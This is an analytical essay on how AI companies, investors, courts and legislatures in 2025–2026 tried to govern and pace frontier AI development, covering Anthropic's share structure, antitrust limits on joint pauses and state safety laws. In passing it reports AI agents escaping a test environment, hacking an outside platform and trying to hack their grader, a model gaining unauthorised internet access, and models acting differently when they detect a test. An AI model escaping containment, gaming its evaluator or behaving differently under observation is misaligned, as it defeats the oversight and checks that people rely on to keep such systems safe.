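By 2025, investors had attached conditions to the money they gave OpenAI. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, made $22.5 billion contingent on a restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Obsolete put the amount OpenAI might have had to repay investors at $26.6 billion, though the two sums may overlap.

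The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, pushed the other way. Under earlier proposals, the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants, with little control over the business. OpenAI made several changes after nearly a year of talks, as its chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged in his announcement, *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He called the new structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Investors got ordinary shares without a profit cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and replace every director of the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation initially held 26 percent of the business, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent.

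An agreement with California's attorney general also allows the foundation's safety committee to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule Altman to use this power.

Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so replacing that board would largely mean replacing themselves. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The foundation also has a financial interest in the business, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so a safety decision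 that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the foundation $13 billion.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. The law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk bid so far above what advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors could hardly refuse, whatever they thought of him as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed more than the price. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say this duty leaves Anthropic wide leeway in deciding what counts as a benefit. Delaware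 law lets shareholders, but not the other people affected, sue over how directors balance these interests.

Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect four of the seven directors. In October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it disclosed a second center of control. The classes of stock in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divide up votes and profits as follows:

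| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
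| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's public offering in November raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got almost no control, and Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". An impatient fund cannot replace the board or force a sale of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that they would keep their say over the controlling vote. Their special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

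It is less clear who can overrule the trust. The trust agreement is not public, but the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If that is right, the trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from Anthropic's own leaders. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing that explicitly requires the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

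Anthropic still needs money, even if its shareholders have no effective votes. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the leases equal about six years of revenue at that rate. Revenue had grown 45 percent in three months, and the commitments look affordable if that growth continues. But a company that needs such growth to pay for its commitments will find it hard to slow down, whoever elects its directors.

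### How the promises to pause changed

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, except in extreme emergencies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The company committed not to release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and not to develop one further if the risk remained above "high".

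In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent ones. Its reasoning was that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. It said it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, welcomes the openness of such a conditional rule but calls it "a relaxation of commitments". OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, but promised to announce any change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

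In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Mowshowitz interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later the company delayed a training run on its own.

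By June 2026, OpenAI had stopped emphasizing its promise to assist a safer rival but had not formally withdrawn it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention of the promise in the principles that OpenAI published in April. Instead, OpenAI said it expected to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The 2018 charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June.

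Kaplan's reasoning fits Polborn's model, in which one developer's extra care does not reduce the risk. But even if that model is right, the competitor exceptions are flawed because they let a company loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless without requiring it to tighten them again when the rival improves. Each company also judges for itself whether its exception applies.

### Does competition wear down standards or raise them?

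Critics can point out that OpenAI began with no investors, then took on investors but capped their profits, and finally removed the cap. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, notes that the company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates that deletion to 2024 and suspects that the company wanted to focus on financial returns. But a mission statement is weak evidence of how a company behaves, and OpenAI's safety committee got its power to halt releases a year after the deletion.

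The nonprofit kept legal control, with help from two public officials whom OpenAI's investors could not replace. Rivals were only partly to blame for what was lost, since advanced AI would be expensive to develop even without them. But OpenAI needed so much money because it had decided to stay at the frontier.

Anthropic defends its place at the frontier by arguing that it can start a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to match its standards to win over customers, employees and governments. The best evidence for this is that two rival labs adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy (Gadinis, 2026). Anthropic's founders also say that they held back its most capable model until they had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

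But rivals can copy weaker standards too. OpenAI added its competitor exception six months after Anthropic did. Imitation is also likely to work best for the kinds of safety that customers pay for. Gadinis notes that Anthropic's biggest clients include banks, insurers and drugmakers, which want predictable software. None of them has much reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of a global catastrophe, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

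Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, doubt that markets reliably punish recklessness. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people; both companies remain giants. They add that Anthropic has changed its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them.

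A careful company also adds a competitor to the race, which sharply raises the danger in Gan's model. The model assumes that the newcomer has no influence on its rivals' standards, so it cannot show whether Anthropic has done more good than harm. It does suggest that rivals copying a few policy documents would not be enough, and that the standards would have to reduce the danger a great deal to make up for the faster race.

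### Whether a perfect company could decide for everyone

Even if Anthropic's trustees were wise, incorruptible and impossible to overrule, and always chose the level of risk they thought best for humanity, their choice would not be a collective decision, though it might be far better than the market's. The people who bear the risk would have no forum and could not remove trustees who turned out to be wrong. This matters even with excellent trustees because people disagree about how much danger to accept for faster medical progress, and no expertise can settle that for them. Taylor writes that AI must develop in a way that "reflects the world's collective interests", but OpenAI's structure has no procedure for finding out what people around the world want. Both companies have run projects to gather public input, but these did not give the public a binding vote.

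Of those involved, the California and Delaware attorneys general come closest to representing the public, because voters elect them. But the two states have only about half a percent of the world's population, and the attorneys general were enforcing charity law, not deciding how fast AI should advance.

Outsiders also know too little to judge how well the companies use their freedom. Aprill notes that companies do not have to publish much about their governance. Anthropic warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. Gadinis therefore considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's system.

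Above all, a company can restrict only its own conduct. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. The government labeled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's restraint did bring it some customers, who switched from ChatGPT to Claude in support. But OpenAI had already signed its own deal with the Department of War on February 28.

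## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down

Slowing the whole AI field takes either an agreement among rivals or an order from a government. Between June and November 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies said publicly that they wanted the field to slow down. By the end of November they had signed a voluntary accord that set no limit on the pace of development, and two of them had briefly held back some of their work.

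### From a conditional offer to a three-step plan

The first proposal came in June from the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, described a trend toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Claude agents had also run a research project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23 percent of the performance that weak supervision loses. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Favaro and Clark thought AI could not yet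 build its successor unaided but might do so before most institutions were prepared.

They also made an offer, saying they expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. In effect, they were saying that Anthropic was in an assurance game and would be careful if its rivals were.

A coordinated pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop on the same terms, after agreeing in advance what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge disputes. Each company would also have to check that the others were complying, although a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Favaro and Clark noted that arms control treaties took decades to develop that kind of inspection and trust. One company could pause immediately, but they thought this would mostly change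 which company was in front.

On July 28, staff at several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories warned that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" once AI automates AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

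The statement had 1,224 signatories a day later, when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By one estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's company, xAI, was missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

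Nate Soares thought the wording far too soft. The signatories had written that a better future was "not guaranteed", although expert estimates of the chance that AI destroys civilization run from 2 percent to over 90 percent. Soares said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign even if they disagreed about the danger or thought a slowdown premature. The vagueness probably won the statement many of its signatures, but it also means the list doesn't show how many signatories wanted to slow down that summer.

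A week before the launch, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August as a result. Pachocki then wrote that no company had solved alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Yet in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

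Amodei published his own plan on September 12. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

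1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
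3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei had seen little point in the pause that campaigners called for in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

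Amodei's main rivals, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, both agreed within hours. Altman wrote that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), a specific promise that outsiders could later check. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*), which did not commit him to anything.

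OpenAI paused again eight days later, on September 20. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Both of OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own systems, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

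Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The obstacle is the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how the Act could apply.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output, since companies that jointly produce less can usually charge more. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

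A safety argument might fail even if a court agreed to weigh it. In the 1970s, a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition gives better results, so an industry could not defend itself by claiming that competition was too dangerous in its field.

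That reasoning works well for a price war, where customers gain because companies fail to cooperate, but less well for a catastrophic risk, since most of the people in danger have no dealings with the companies. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient toward pauses that follow from monitored safety tests. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it that a pause could lead to years in court, class actions, and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

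The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares several ways of setting this up, along with a legal requirement:

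| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because the companies have agreed on nothing | Rivals can carry on |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test still halts its rivals' work, which resembles an agreement among them |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement with one another | High | A court may condemn it automatically |
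| Congress orders every company to stop at set thresholds | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | In June 2026 Felstead saw no sign of such a law |

For a pause to last, companies have to commit to it, notify one another, allow checks and penalize cheating. A plaintiff would use those same facts to prove that the companies had made an agreement. A collective decision has to be binding and verifiable, but the better a private pact meets those conditions, the more legal risk it faces.

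Informal encouragement from officials would not solve the antitrust problem. On September 3, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on the pace of AI development, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise gasoline prices by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

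Formal guidance would help more. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into how they should treat collaboration among competitors, could say when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. But customers and state attorneys general, whom federal enforcement policy does not bind, could still sue the companies. Only a statute would largely remove the problem. Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI companies, because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

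### The White House accord

On September 29, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord was the government's first response to the companies, and it contained no statute or limit. "Super Intelligence" was the administration's new official name for AI in general, so the accord's title did not refer only to systems far beyond human ability. The executives at the White House that day included Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. OpenAI's second pause was still in force at the time.

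The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes as internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board oversight. Amodei later wrote that the accord also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

The companies had made joint promises before. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and those four and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Like those commitments, the new accord gives outsiders a common standard for judging the companies. Outside audits could supply some of the shared information that a later agreement would need.

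But the accord doesn't bind anyone, so it isn't a common rule. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) described it as "morally binding", and the signatories face no penalty if they break it. The American chemical industry's self-regulation has the same weakness. The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, and the signatories left room for later legislation.

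The accord also did not limit the speed of AI development, although Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for a slower pace 17 days before. In Gan's model, requiring more safety work without limiting speed still leaves the chance of catastrophe above 50 percent. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Omitting a limit had an advantage for the companies, because audits and board oversight carry much less antitrust risk than a joint cut in output.

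### A six-week delay and the lead over China

Two months later, Anthropic went further on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and presented the company's own measures as first steps toward following them. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic's shares had begun trading 11 days earlier, but its new public shareholders had almost no voting power to oppose the decision.

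Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next ones. This delay is aimed directly at recursive self-improvement, because each generation of models would start speeding up research a little later.

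The AI Futures Project used a model to estimate how much time these measures gain. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in this model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. This is probably because Anthropic delayed one training run but not its research, so the run can use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

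The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic continued it throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians from very wide distributions. They also measure only delay, and 100 more people working on safety could reduce the danger without delaying anything.

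Even so, the time gained is far less than the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. He wants the law to impose a longer waiting period on every frontier company. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

Lifland's main objection is that a purely American slowdown could not last long enough to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is much shorter, so the United States would have to speed up again or be overtaken long before the work was done. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate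 an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. He wants talks with China and welcomed the incident hotline that came out of the Trump–Xi summit in September. He would still keep American export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful work can make the risks so small, but agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China.

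Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, a domestic slowdown could give researchers most of the time they need, provided the American lead lasts that long. If it takes a decade, the same slowdown would mainly use up the lead. No one has good evidence for either estimate, which favors starting talks with China early, since they will be needed if alignment takes a decade and would do little harm if it is quicker. In both cases, China's progress limits how long the United States can go slowly without an agreement, so American companies and voters would not set the pace alone.

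### Whether the companies should set the pace

Some critics think the companies should have no part in designing their own restraints. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is probably sincere but calls it a mistake to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines.

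Pay also makes it hard to keep evaluators independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers pay them as well as its staff, they are hardly independent. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

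In his November essay, Amodei answers part of this objection by calling for a law that would require every frontier company to accept evaluators, and for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. Anthropic could not then send away evaluators whose findings it disliked. The law would still have to specify who pays the evaluators, and Karpf would object that Amodei was once again helping to write the rules for his own industry. Karpf would rather have existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for the harm they do. Liability is useful for ordinary harms, but it is a poor deterrent for the worst ones, because no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people and nobody could sue after human extinction.

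Karpf also argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. Amodei gave this argument some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front, and agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law partly for this reason. But a rule can help both the leader and the public, and a leading company is unlikely to accept one that would make it lose its lead. The support of Altman and Musk is weak evidence either way, because companies that are behind may also gain when the leader slows down. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of good faith, since the company did not wait for its rivals to match it, although it gave up little if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only a few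 days.

The harshest critics doubt that the companies ever wanted restraint. They can point to a statement that asked for tools instead of a slowdown, the release of GPT-6 Astra just after a pause, and an accord without a speed limit. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to lead its "race to the top", and that this draws its rivals into both races. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

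The companies' behavior in 2026 fits either view. A company that sincerely wants a common rule, but believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing, will keep racing until the rule exists, and so will a company that only wants to look responsible. Once a legislature proposes a bill that would bind every company, the sincere company should support it and the other should lobby to weaken it.

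## Legislation and elections in the United States and the European Union

A legislature can bind every company in its territory, which no company board or voluntary accord can do. Reformers conclude that AI needs no new kind of institution, since ordinary democratic governments already decide which drugs and aircraft can go on sale. American states and the European Union have passed laws about the catastrophic risks of AI, but none of these laws limits how fast AI advances.

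### State laws from SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. Legislators had already weakened the bill by replacing a planned enforcement department with a board, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

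Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law about only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But exactly a year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties apply to even fewer developers. Those duties cover companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

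An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "very light-touch". Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not punish whistleblowers. But the framework does not have to meet any particular standard. During the bill's passage, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

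SB 53 gives voluntary promises some legal force, because a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law. The company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law did not stop Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its promise to pause. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone is killed or injured, or if the model deceived the developer to escape its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it is unclear whether SB 53 required a report.

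New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn it into a copy of SB 53. She signed it after legislative leaders agreed to remove the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than SB 53's, and it is creating an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

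Illinois has since passed the same type of law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a free-market think tank, defends all three states' laws, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, so mandatory disclosure is the right place to start. Amodei gave a similar defense in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), saying that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form they would take. But he thought that stage was over, and he now wanted the government to treat frontier models like airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers.

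### Attempts to override the states

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Many AI companies and their allies in Washington want federal law to override, or "preempt", state laws so that developers need not follow fifty sets of rules. This is reasonable if Congress replaces the state laws with a national law, which would come closer to a common rule. The first attempt offered no replacement. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

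In December 2025, President Trump tried again with Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, published on Schneier on Security, argued that the order went against the wishes of voters in both Republican-run and Democratic-run states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the California and Illinois laws stand unless a court or Congress overturns them.

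In Congress, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, some of its backers introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with more duties for larger developers. The bill would therefore require the audits that California dropped.

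Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by September 17, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse when the new Congress takes over, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The November 2026 elections

AI-focused super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $72.3 million before the midterm elections, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that favor light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favor stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future, the largest network favoring light regulation, received $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. On the other side, the AI company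 Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

The industry's spending seems to have had little effect. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reported that Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, a Senate contest in South Carolina. Two other groups campaigned against the industry's allies, and all 11 of their targets lost. However, Democrats won so widely that these groups' spending may have changed few results.

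Democrats took both houses of Congress, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the result. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The poll is compatible with Hashim's view, since a voter who cares about AI may have planned to vote for the same party anyway. The poll also combined AI with data centers, so it can't show how many of these voters were thinking about catastrophic risk.

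Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, possibly one that requires government approval for the most powerful models. The day after the election, he thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto.

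A veto is therefore the main obstacle. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen of Columbia University said the Trump administration would veto anything Congress enacted. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen how inaction had hurt them and might cooperate. Leicht argued before the election, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, that the best chance to pass AI policy would come right after the midterms and end when the next primaries began.

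### Why voters can block a building but not a training run

Voters had a more direct say over data centers. Of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, 40 went against the industry. The morning after the vote, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data center capacity, according to Hashim.

A town can easily decide whether to allow a data center. The town controls the land, and the company needs permits before it can build. The people who worry about noise, water and electricity bills mostly live nearby and can vote. If the town refuses, anyone can see whether the company has complied. Local votes on data centers meet all five conditions for a collective decision, at least for the local harms.

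A company can train an AI model in any large data center it already has, without a local permit and often without outsiders knowing. If the model is dangerous, it may harm people thousands of miles away, and a town that refuses to host the computers remains just as exposed. The company can also build somewhere else. Elon Musk responded to the results by saying that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

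Local votes could still slow AI indirectly if enough towns joined in. In Gan's model, the industry's compute doubles every six months, and racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months. If compute doubled only once a year and companies kept the same share for research, the period would last about 22 or 23 months under Gan's assumptions, a modest gain for such a large cut in growth. Companies could also protect their research by leaving less compute for customers, but they couldn't get around a law aimed at training that way.

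### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has gone further than any American state. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

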